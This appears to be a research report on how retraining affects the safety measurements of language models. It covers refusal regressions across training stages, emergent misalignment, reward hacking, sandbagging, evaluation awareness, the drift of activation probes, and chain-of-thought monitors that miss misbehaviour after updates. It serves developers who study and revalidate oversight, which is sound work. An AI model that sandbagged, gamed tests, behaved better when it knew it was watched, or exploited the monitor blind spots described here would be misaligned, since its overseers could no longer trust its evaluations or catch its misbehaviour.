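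The researchers got the opposite result when they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's public service, where the retrained models fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original. OpenAI had probably added safeguards, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of the data. A developer can close a monitoring gap by checking a retrained model before releasing it. According to the log of one job, OpenAI's system checked the new model against its usage policies for 13 minutes before letting the customer use it.

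Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the randomness from a model's answers. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested one checkpoint of the open model OLMo 3 twice with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next word at every step. On SORRY-Bench, 3.0% of its answers were unsafe in one run and 3.9% in the other, and only 63% of the answers were identical. When another model's answers diverged in the same way, the researchers suspected rounding. The order in which a computer adds numbers can depend on how it groups requests, and the resulting tiny difference in rounding can change one word and then everything after it.

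A single test can make a retrained model look safer or less safe than it is. Latif and colleagues used three methods to strengthen the refusals of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. In one test with greedy decoding on 200 requests, the version trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, had an unsafe rate 3.0 points above the original model's. In a second greedy test of the same weights, the rate was 5.5 points below the original's. When they sampled eight answers per request, the difference was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +1.6. The grader did not cause the swing, because it gave the same verdict all five times on almost 99% of the saved answers. GRPO also had the highest average training reward of the three methods, so the reward could not replace a separate test.

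### From one training stage to the next

The developer of OLMo 3 publishes a checkpoint from each stage, so Latif and colleagues could follow the 7-billion-parameter version throughout training. Two models are trained from the same base model. Instruct answers directly, while Think writes out its reasoning first. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers gave each checkpoint 436 requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, another public set of hazardous prompts, and took one greedy answer to each. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the final answer gave harmful help.

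| OLMo 3 checkpoint | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers on AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

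Supervised fine-tuning brought most of the improvement, and DPO then reversed some of it in both branches. On AILuminate, the final Instruct model gave unsafe answers twice as often as the checkpoint from two stages earlier. The difference of 5 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 1.1 even without a paired comparison. On SORRY-Bench, the same two checkpoints scored 3.0% and 3.9%, and the researchers got the same 0.9-point difference when they tested the earlier checkpoint twice. A developer using only SORRY-Bench would therefore have had no good evidence of the regression that AILuminate, the larger suite, shows clearly.

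At a minimum, a developer should repeat its safety tests after every stage, including stages meant to improve the model's answers. But the published checkpoints come from one run of each branch, so they can't show how often DPO would do this. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that DPO reduced the success rate of attacks on another open model, Apertus-8B, after researchers chose the training data to improve safety. The effect of a stage seems to depend more on its data than on its method.

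How safety scores move also depends on earlier training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tested versions of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 that received different data at the end of pre-training, followed by identical fine-tuning and DPO. It repeated these later stages with three seeds. After fine-tuning, the versions scored about the same on capability checks. During DPO their refusals eroded, but less in the version that had seen safety data at the end of pre-training. Testing that is frequent enough for one base model may therefore be too infrequent for another, even when the rest of the training is the same.

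Latif and colleagues also tested five versions of OLMo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on different kinds of task. On SORRY-Bench, the version trained to follow instructions gave unsafe answers to 10.3% of requests, the coding version to 25.7% and the mathematics version to 35.1%. The version for general tasks reached 55.7%, above the base model's 39.0%. Results can therefore differ widely after reinforcement learning, but one checkpoint of each version is not enough to establish which feature of the tasks caused the differences.

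A change of settings can affect the score as much as a stage of training. Qwen3, a family of open models, can answer with its reasoning mode on or off. Latif and colleagues compared the two modes on the same weights at four sizes:

| Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
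| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

In a paired test, the difference was significant at the three smaller sizes and narrowly missed significance at the largest (p = 0.0535). When the researchers also counted harmful content in the reasoning itself, the increase was 5 to 13 points and was significant at every size.

Temperature mattered less within the usual range. The unsafe rate of OLMo 3's first Instruct checkpoint on SORRY-Bench stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% at temperatures from 0 to 1.0, but rose to 8.3% at 1.3. At 1.6 the rate fell again because the output had degenerated. Unfinished answers can also produce a low rate. Under greedy decoding, VibeThinker-3B often got stuck repeating itself and completed only 64% of its answers on AILuminate. Of the completed answers, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the unfinished answers as safe would have lowered the rate to 11.7%.

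Rewording the requests had the largest effect. The researchers rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles and used the benchmark's own grader, which has a different threshold, to count how many each model fulfilled. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share rose from 13.1% with the original wording to 91.5% with the most effective style. For Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable commercial model, it rose from 23.2% to 58.5%. These increases come from the worst of 20 results, so they overstate the effect of ordinary rewording, but they are far larger than any of the changes between stages after supervised fine-tuning. If a developer always tests with the same wording, retraining could make a model more vulnerable to other wordings without changing its score.

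### Whether the change is gradual or sudden

If safety declines gradually, testing twice as often halves the largest drop that can go unnoticed. If it declines suddenly, testing more often doesn't make the drop smaller and only shortens the time the changed model runs before someone notices.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten conversations in which the model took on the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. None of the conversations was explicitly harmful. The share of answers with the worst grade rose steeply, from zero before training to 7% after three epochs, 49% after five and 87% after ten. A test after three epochs would have detected only the start of this increase.

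The most detailed evidence on timing comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, its answers to questions on other subjects expressed a willingness to harm people.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model on 5,400 coding examples in about 40 steps, with two seeds, and saved a checkpoint every few steps. To test a model, they had it complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Because any fine-tuning can lower the score a little, they compared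 each model with a copy trained on secure code.

DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the models, had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8, but its safety score had not declined significantly with either seed. The score then fell sharply and ended training 3.1 points below the comparison model's with one seed and 4.4 points below with the other. A developer that tested every fifth step would have found the decline within about 640 training examples, while one that tested only at step 8 and at the end would have missed it for up to 32 of the 40 steps.

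The random seed affected when safety scores declined. For the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the last checkpoint without a significant decline was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A test at step 24 would therefore have found a significant decline in the second run but not in the first. This model and one other were the only open models that became misaligned with both seeds, while three others did so with one seed. A developer therefore can't rely on an earlier run of the same recipe to decide when to test or to predict whether the model will become misaligned.

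The training data also affected when models became misaligned. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. With insecure code, the average was 93%. The coding models' progress on their task was almost uncorrelated with their alignment scores, so developers couldn't have used it to decide when to test. They couldn't have relied on a single safety measure for this either, because only five of the 15 cases with a significant decline in alignment or truthfulness declined in both.

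Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training early. In five of the seven affected coding runs, the last checkpoint without a significant decline had learned at least 90% of the task. But a test on a limited sample can miss a small decline, so one may already have begun by that checkpoint. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), however, tried different learning schedules for one narrow task in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong case in which a model fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned. They also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards, which might help developers choose questions for a short test to run often.

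A change may also look sudden partly because of how researchers measure it. Many studies count an answer as misaligned only if its score falls below a threshold. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and their average falls steadily from 60 to 20. With a threshold of 30, the share of misaligned answers is 0.1% when the average is 60, 2% at 50, 16% at 40, 50% at 30 and 84% at 20. About four-fifths of the increase happens in the second half of the decline. A developer that also tracks the average would see the problem earlier.

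In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found other reasons to doubt that the change is always abrupt. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice and tested it on eight harmless questions, with 50 answers to each. Misalignment rose quickly on the risky advice, dropped within the first 40 safe examples, and stayed low even when they returned to the risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, much of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again. So if a developer fixes a misaligned model with a little extra training, the fix may not survive the next update. StrongREJECT, a standard test of harmful requests, showed no strong sign of the misalignment at any point, because the change was in the model's answers to harmless questions.

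These researchers all used fixed sets of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples and may discover a way to earn reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which training on reward hacking caused broader misalignment even though the tasks were harmless. In a real reinforcement-learning run, this kind of training would begin when the model first earned reward from an exploit. The developer couldn't know in advance when that would happen, so tests on a fixed schedule could easily miss it. A sudden jump in reward, or the first exploit that a monitor flags, would be a good reason for an extra test.

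### What small models can show about frontier runs

Researchers can run experiments on small open models that would be too expensive on frontier models, such as repeating a training run with five seeds or testing every checkpoint. These experiments show that training on harmless data can weaken refusals, that a later training stage can undo part of an earlier one's effect, and that a single test run can be misleading. Frontier developers have good reason to look for the same effects, though the size and timing are less likely to carry over to their models.

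In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, only models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned with both seeds, and the smallest barely changed. The correlation between a model's size and how much alignment it lost was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. A researcher who tested only models of the size Fraser and colleagues used would have concluded that insecure code did no broader harm. Models that were better aligned at the start also tended to lose more alignment. This is worrying for frontier models, which have had extensive safety training, but it may only mean that some models are more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

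The experiments also differ from frontier runs in how the models are trained. Many of them trained only a small set of added weights, for between 40 and a few thousand steps. A frontier run can be far longer and mix safety data with other training data, which might slow the decline in safety scores or hide it in the average. Developers can also reduce the risk by lowering the learning rate. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut it to 3% of the default for GPT-4o, the loss of alignment shrank by about three quarters, while the model kept 98% of its performance on the task.

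A frontier developer can rarely afford to repeat a whole training run, so it won't know how much a result depends on the random seed. It can still test the current checkpoint for safety directly, but the uncertainty matters a great deal if it wants to skip a test because the model from the last run passed.

Developers could monitor a model for some of the time between safety tests using signals that take fewer resources to measure. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a method from Fierro and Roger that compares the direction in which the weights are moving with a direction known to produce misalignment, without asking the model any questions. The evidence comes from models with 7 billion parameters. Rao and colleagues looked instead for a sharp turn in the path of the weights and saw one in the first phase of training but not in the later phases, even though the model's behaviour changed in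 those too. Until such a signal has worked on large models, developers can use it to decide when to run extra tests, but not to justify skipping planned ones.

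## Experiments on whether monitors and graders still work after retraining

Retraining a model can change the error rate of a monitor or grader that engineers checked on an earlier checkpoint, even if nobody alters the monitor or grader, because the activity, reasoning or answers it receives now come from a different model. The clearest evidence comes from probes, because researchers can run the same prompts through the old and new weights.

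### Probes of internal activity

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Probes need much less computing power than a second model that reads the text. Google has used research on probes in deploying them to detect misuse of its Gemini models.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, describe how to fit one. They took 4,000 prompts, half harmful and half benign, ran them through a model and recorded the activations at one layer, averaged over each prompt. They put the activations on a common scale and used logistic regression to give each a weight. The probe's score for a new prompt x is then

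s(x) = w · z(x) + b

where z(x) is the list of rescaled activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Last, they set the threshold T, the score at which the probe raises a flag. They scored 1,000 other benign prompts and chose T so that at most 1% of them would be flagged, which put it near the tenth-highest score.

Retraining changes the activations, but the rescaling, w, b and T were set using the old ones. If the benign scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that gives 1% false alarms is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If retraining raises the average by half a standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises to 3.4%, and if the standard deviation also grows by a fifth, it rises to 6.4%. In Shire and Kim's second set of updates, the average and standard deviation of the benign scores accounted for the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 comparisons,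 while the average alone did so in 73%.

AUROC, a common measure of a probe's quality, doesn't change under such a shift. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. If all scores rise together, their ranking and the AUROC stay the same, even though many more benign prompts now exceed the threshold.

Shire and Kim tested frozen probes and thresholds on 16 public updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The worst case was the update from base Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version, where the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts, up from 40%, so the main drawback was the extra false alarms. Across 18 combinations of update and dataset, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The table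 shows some of the updates to models that were already instruction-tuned, and the post-training stages of two other models.

| Update | False alarms multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught before | Harmful prompts caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 | 2.25 | 77.3% | 83.9% |
| OLMo 2, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.87 | 71.0% | 89.8% |
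| OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 1.05 | 82.9% | 83.7% |
| OLMo 2, DPO to reinforcement learning | 1.06 | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 0.78 | 82.5% | 77.8% |

The first row is the most worrying for safety. The probe lost half of its detections, but an engineer watching the flags would only have seen fewer of them, which could just as well mean that users were sending fewer harmful prompts. AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, too small a change to be a useful warning.

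In OLMo 2, the threshold moved most at supervised fine-tuning and very little afterwards. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a similar pattern in the same model with a different kind of probe, whose accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. But in Shire and Kim's experiment, the prompt format also changed at supervised fine-tuning, and the Llama update changed the default system text, so new weights may not explain the whole shift. When they read the activations at the prompt's last position, three of the updates moved into a different category, one of them from too many false alarms to too few. A developer therefore can't use results like these to predict how its own probe will behave.

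Small numerical differences between computers do not explain why probes' results change after retraining. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) kept the weights fixed and varied the batch size and numerical precision. On prompts, the probes' accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point, and fewer than one in a thousand verdicts flipped.

The kind of training mattered more than the amount. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one copy of a Mistral model on general instructions from Alpaca and another on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The error in the false-alarm rate, averaged over layers on a logarithmic scale, was more than five times as large after the safety training as after the general training. In both cases, the error was largest after 25 steps, the shortest run they tried. They trained each version only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a developer shouldn't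 assume that a short round of safety training leaves its safety monitors intact.

Some updates also make the ranking worse. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four subjects and tested them on twelve modified versions of two open models. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. It fell that much in only about 2% of cases after quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision without further training. Across all the modifications, drops of that size were most common for personal information probes (57% of cases) and least common for refusal probes (8%). Shire and Kim found no drop that large in their 18 comparisons and could not explain why their results were milder.

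*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict how well a model would do on ordinary tasks, then applied the same probes to later checkpoints. One type of probe remained accurate, but the score of another, which works by adjusting particular weights of the model, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 as those weights changed.

The information a probe needs usually survives retraining. When Duan fitted new probes to the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. But a refitted probe can work even when the model's behaviour has changed. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* followed a version of OLMo 3 through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's recall of information from its context fell from 59% to 51%, while a refitted probe of that information showed no detectable trend.

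### Monitors that read the chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a monitor can read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that such monitoring might stop working as developers scaled up reinforcement learning. Earlier training methods relied almost entirely on data that people had written or judged, whereas training that rewards only the result does not specifically reward a model for keeping its reasoning readable.

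In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presented 13 tests of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. In some of them, researchers change something in the model's task, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the answer changed. The score, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it, is

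g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of the cases and correctly clears 80% of the rest scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. More capable monitors score higher on the same model, so comparing checkpoints is fair only with the same monitor.

OpenAI tracked this measure during two of its frontier reinforcement-learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI cautioned that it had studied only two runs and that much larger ones might give a different result. It also trained a series of models of different sizes and found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match a larger one's ability while being easier to monitor. A developer that moves to a larger model and shortens its reasoning could therefore lose monitorability even if reinforcement learning did not reduce it.

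One of the 13 tests, which measured sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), had seemed to show a decline late in training. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues traced the decline to how they had selected problems, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. They had run the model on each problem 30 times with an intervention meant to cause sandbagging and 30 times without it, and kept every problem on which the model sandbagged more often with the intervention. About half of the problems pass that rule by chance when the intervention has no effect. As training went on, the intervention worked on fewer problems, so these false cases came to dominate the score.

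The new method uses 18 of each 30 attempts to decide whether the intervention had an effect and the other 12 to measure monitorability, so that a lucky result can't both select a problem and inflate its score. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified, and OpenAI now treats the measure as unreliable from that point. This removes the evidence of a decline but doesn't show that monitorability held up. The same difficulty will recur whenever training makes the misbehaviour in a test rare, because too few cases remain to test the monitor.

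In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that it was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card calls the decrease substantial and reports significantly lower scores at most output lengths. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that it tested the model both with and without incentives to avoid detection, and that its standard tests also showed a decrease.

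OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The number of flags depends on both how often the model misbehaves and what share of misbehaviour the monitor catches, so halving either would halve the flags. If the monitor relied on the chain of thought, some of the drop in flags could come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour. Astra also did better in OpenAI's separate alignment tests, which makes it less likely that missed misbehaviour explains the whole drop, but the flags alone don't show how much Astra's behaviour improved.

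The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, either, because OpenAI had also changed the pre-training data. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a new "looped" architecture as well, which passes activity through the same layers more than once. Some safety experts Fortune interviewed worried more about later models that might take this design further than about Astra's own reasoning.

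Training can also raise monitorability. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that carries more information about their output. In three test models whose reasoning had become less informative, this training restored most or all of the lost monitorability. But it also changes the model's weights, so a developer that used it would have to repeat its other tests on the new weights.

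### Tests that the model recognises

A behavioural test can stop being valid even when its tasks, harness and grader stay the same. The usual reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI studied a training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

A change of that size can move a score by itself. If a is the share of tests the model recognises, the failure rate that testers observe is

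f = (1 − a) × f₀ + a × f₁

where f₀ is the failure rate when the model doesn't recognise the test and f₁ the rate when it does. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time when unaware and never when aware. As a rises from 2% to 20.6%, the observed rate falls from 9.8% to 7.9%, although the model behaves no better in either situation.

Testers can't simply correct for this, because they don't know a. They usually count how often the model writes that it may be in a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this gives only a lower bound, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The paper also cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress such remarks. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it, which fits the usual assumption that f₁ is lower than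 f₀.

OpenAI later found an opposite case, in which tests made models look worse than they were. Models that engaged in metagaming, which the GPT-6 Astra system card defines as reasoning about how one will be graded, rewarded or monitored, often respected warnings more in production than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what a model believes the test is for. For example, a model that thinks a test is about finishing the task might treat a warning as another obstacle to get around.

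Even so, the models that scored better in OpenAI's tests tended to do better in production. As with the probes, the ranking was more reliable than the scores themselves. A developer can therefore still use such a test to choose between versions, but a 5% failure rate in the test may not mean a 5% failure rate in production. Before requiring a new version to stay below a fixed limit, the developer would need to check what production failure rate that limit now corresponds to.

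One way to check is to measure the same behaviour in two matched settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls the difference the safety validity gap:

SVG = |S₁ − S₂|

where S₁ and S₂ are the scores in the two settings. The paper also runs harmless prompts through both, where the gap should be close to zero, to make sure that the method isn't creating a difference of its own. After retraining, the developer needs this gap for both versions. Suppose the old version respects 90% of warnings in the test-like setting and 93% in the other, and the new one respects 88% and 96%. The test alone would show a small regression, while behaviour in the more realistic setting had improved. Because OpenAI's result shows that the gap can run in either direction, developers should record its sign as well as its size.

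OpenAI warns that a newer model may easily see through a test environment that seemed real to the previous generation, and that inconsistencies in the simulated tools can reveal even replayed production conversations as tests. A gap close to zero may then mean only that the model recognised both settings as tests.

### Graders with different standards

In their tests of OLMo 3 and Qwen3, Latif and colleagues included the grader, or judge, in their definition of an unsafe rate. The rate also depends on what the judge is given: the final answer, the reasoning and answer separately (counting harm in either), or the whole output together.

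They also used judges other than Claude Haiku 4.5. A version of Mistral-7B decided whether a model had fulfilled the SORRY-Bench requests, and Llama Guard 2, a model built to classify unsafe text, graded answers on AILuminate. The researchers warn that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable.

Simple arithmetic shows how misleading a switch can be. If p is the true share of unsafe answers, a grader reports

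p × (share of unsafe answers it catches) + (1 − p) × (share of safe answers it wrongly flags)

Say grader A catches 95% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, while grader B catches 80% and wrongly flags 5%.

| True unsafe rate | Grader A reports | Grader B reports |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.8% | 8.0% |
| 8% | 8.5% | 11.0% |

A developer that switched from grader A to grader B between two equally safe versions would report a rise from 4.8% to 8.0%. A developer that switched from B to A while the true rate doubled would report 8.0% and then 8.5%, and would probably conclude that nothing had changed. Using either grader throughout would reveal the increase, though B would understate it.

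Keeping the same grader helps only if its error rates stay the same, and retraining the model can change them. A new version might write longer answers, or refuse in a style that the grader mistakes for compliance. This may explain some of the grader errors on GPT-5.2 Instant's jailbreak test.

The risk is greatest when the grader also supplies the reward in training, because the model can then learn from the grader's mistaken scores. Latif and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both to train their safer version of VibeThinker-3B and to evaluate it. They leave open whether an independent judge would find the same gains.

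### Checking an instrument on the new weights

A developer can first check a probe without new labels by running its stored benign prompts through the new weights and counting how many score above the old threshold. Across 156 combinations of update and layer in Shire and Kim's first set, this count identified 94% of the cases in which false alarms had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the others. A check based on AUROC identified 2% of the cases with such changes. The count is imprecise with few prompts. At a true false alarm rate of 1%, a set of 1,000 prompts would usually give between 4 and 16 false alarms, so a modest change is hard to see. With 5,000 prompts, the range is about 36 to 64.

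If the false-alarm rate has moved, the developer can set a new threshold on the same prompts. In Shire and Kim's first set of updates, this brought false alarms back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target on average, but it did not always restore detection. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in false alarms, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after it with the new threshold. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tried the same repair on models fine-tuned with a small number of examples. The average of the probe's accuracy on harmful prompts and its accuracy on benign prompts rose from 60% to 71%, where guessing would give 50%, so much of the error did not come from the threshold.

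The benign prompts also have to resemble what users currently send. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate in one subject area and applied them in others, with the same weights throughout. The median false-alarm rate was 7%, but in the worst twentieth of cases it was at least 26%. A developer that releases an update along with a new product may have to collect new benign prompts as well as set a new threshold.

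Measuring how much a monitor still detects requires labelled harmful cases. A probe that reads prompts can be tested on the old cases, as long as the developer runs them through the new weights. A monitor that reads reasoning or actions needs new transcripts from the new checkpoint, because the old ones record the old version's reasoning and actions. People then have to label the new transcripts without seeing the monitor's verdicts. If the monitor catches 80 of 100 labelled failures, its detection rate is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, and halving that uncertainty takes 400 labelled failures. Developers should also compare the verdicts case by case. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* found that the change in overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because new errors and new successes offset each other.

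If a new threshold isn't enough, the developer can refit the probe on labelled cases or try a repair that needs no labels. Duan ran prompts through both versions of the model and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. Of 216 test cases, 111 needed their ranking repaired, and the map repaired all of them. Shire and Kim found that one form of this map left the false-alarm rate well off target every time, so the developer still has to check the threshold afterwards. A developer with many monitors to revalidate can start with those most likely to have failed. Duan could partly predict which ones these were from the kind of update and the properties of the old probe.

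Labelled cases cover only the failures someone thought to collect. To find others, reviewers can read a random sample of the sessions the monitor did not flag. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of a million sessions and reviewers confirm 600 as failures. They then read 3,000 random unflagged sessions and find three more failures. That rate suggests about 1,000 missed failures across all the unflagged sessions, so the monitor catches roughly 600 of 1,600, or 38%. With only three failures in the sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 17% to 74%.

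Reviewers can narrow that range by reading more of the sessions that scored just below the threshold, as long as they weight each session correctly when they scale up the results. They should still read some sessions with very low scores, because if retraining has changed which activations go with misbehaviour, a frozen probe may score a serious failure as low as an ordinary request.

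## Which version developers tested and which they released

Anyone who did not run the experiments relies on the system card, which some developers call a model card, to learn which version of the model a safety result came from. Cards differ in how precisely they identify the version, and the first public argument this caused was over OpenAI's o1.

### The dispute over o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, along with the o1 system card. The full o1 followed in December with its own card. The analyst Dylan Patel noticed that o1 did worse than o1-preview on many of OpenAI's own tests. He guessed that OpenAI had compressed the model too far or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as "Roon" replied that OpenAI had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. He wrote that the o1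 users had received was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

The tests included OpenAI's preparedness evaluations, which it uses to rate how much a model could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI had rated o1 a medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. Roon defended testing an older checkpoint, saying these tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off what it can do. He also said OpenAI was having to write more cards because progress was so rapid.

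Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that testing a weaker checkpoint can't certify a model as safe, because certification requires an upper limit on what the model can do. OpenAI described its preparedness results as a lower bound even for the checkpoint it had tested, and by Roon's account the released model was better. The o1 column also showed a substantial decline on StrongREJECT's jailbreak tests, and Mowshowitz couldn't tell whether the released model had the same weakness. He also found no results for o1 pro, the more powerful version that OpenAI launched at the same time.

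Mowshowitz thought o1 might deserve a medium rating in more categories, but he would have been surprised by a high one and didn't claim that the model was dangerous. He worried that the same mistakes could one day lead OpenAI to rate a high-risk model as medium. On 11 December he sent OpenAI a draft with questions about which results described the released model, and he had received no substantive answer by the afternoon of 13 December.

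OpenAI later added a section to the o1 card that distinguished a near-final checkpoint from the version released on 5 December. The two shared a base model, but OpenAI had improved how well the released version followed formats and instructions. It judged that the earlier frontier testing still applied to the released version. The preparedness evaluations and external red-teaming used the near-final checkpoint, while the main tests of disallowed content and jailbreaks used the released version. Readers of the card's first edition could not have told which results came from which version.

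Better instruction-following can matter a great deal for an agent. METR, an organisation that measures how well models work on their own, found that o1 in a tailored harness performed about as well as people given two hours per task. It estimated that around 70% of the observed failures were probably spurious, for instance because the model failed to use its tools correctly. Suppose an agent succeeds at 40% of tasks and 70% of its failures are spurious. If late training fixes half of those spurious failures, the agent's success rate rises to 61%, although it has learned nothing new about the tasks. Mowshowitz expected improvements of this sort to take o1 well past the two-hour level.

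### Near-final checkpoints after o1

OpenAI was more explicit about which version it tested for its next reasoning model. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* lists a near-final checkpoint and the launched one, which has the same base model and "small incremental post training improvements". OpenAI carried over the near-final checkpoint's results from red-teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants, and ran all other evaluations on the launched checkpoint.

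Dividing the work this way was sensible, since the tests OpenAI didn't repeat depend on people. Yet red-teaming is also among the tests most likely to give a different result after further post-training, because it measures how a model handles hostile requests. OpenAI's automated tests on the launched checkpoint could have caught a general weakening of refusals, but would have been less likely to catch a weakness that only a skilled attacker would find.

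xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives less information. xAI conducted all of its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint", and the card contains no description of how that checkpoint differed from the release. The difference may have been trivial. But OpenAI at least gave reasons for thinking that its older results still applied, which outsiders could question, while xAI gave none.

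Users also received more than the model's weights. xAI adds a fixed safety prompt and input filters, and its refusal results depend on the prompt. xAI measured honesty on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to lie. Without instructions to be truthful, Grok 4 Fast answered dishonestly 47% of the time with reasoning on and 63% with reasoning off. Adding a few sentences about honesty to the prompt reduced these rates to 21% and 54%.

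It is harder to establish which prompt users got. In describing its honesty test, xAI says that it implemented an instruction against deception in Grok 4 Fast, but in presenting the results, it says that the deployed prompt contains no explicit instruction of this kind. With reasoning on, the rate differs by 26 percentage points depending on which statement is correct. Elsewhere the card describes how xAI trained "Grok 4 Code", apparently because someone reused text written for another model. A card can therefore fail to identify the released version even when the developer knows which weights it tested.

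### Testing several versions and reporting the highest score

Anthropic handles late changes by testing more than one version. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tested several checkpoints, including helpful-only versions and the release candidate. The release candidate was the checkpoint Anthropic intended to ship unless a problem turned up. A helpful-only version is trained without refusals, so testing one shows what the model might do for someone who got around its safeguards. The release candidate's score can understate this if it refuses some of the tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported the highest scores across versions.

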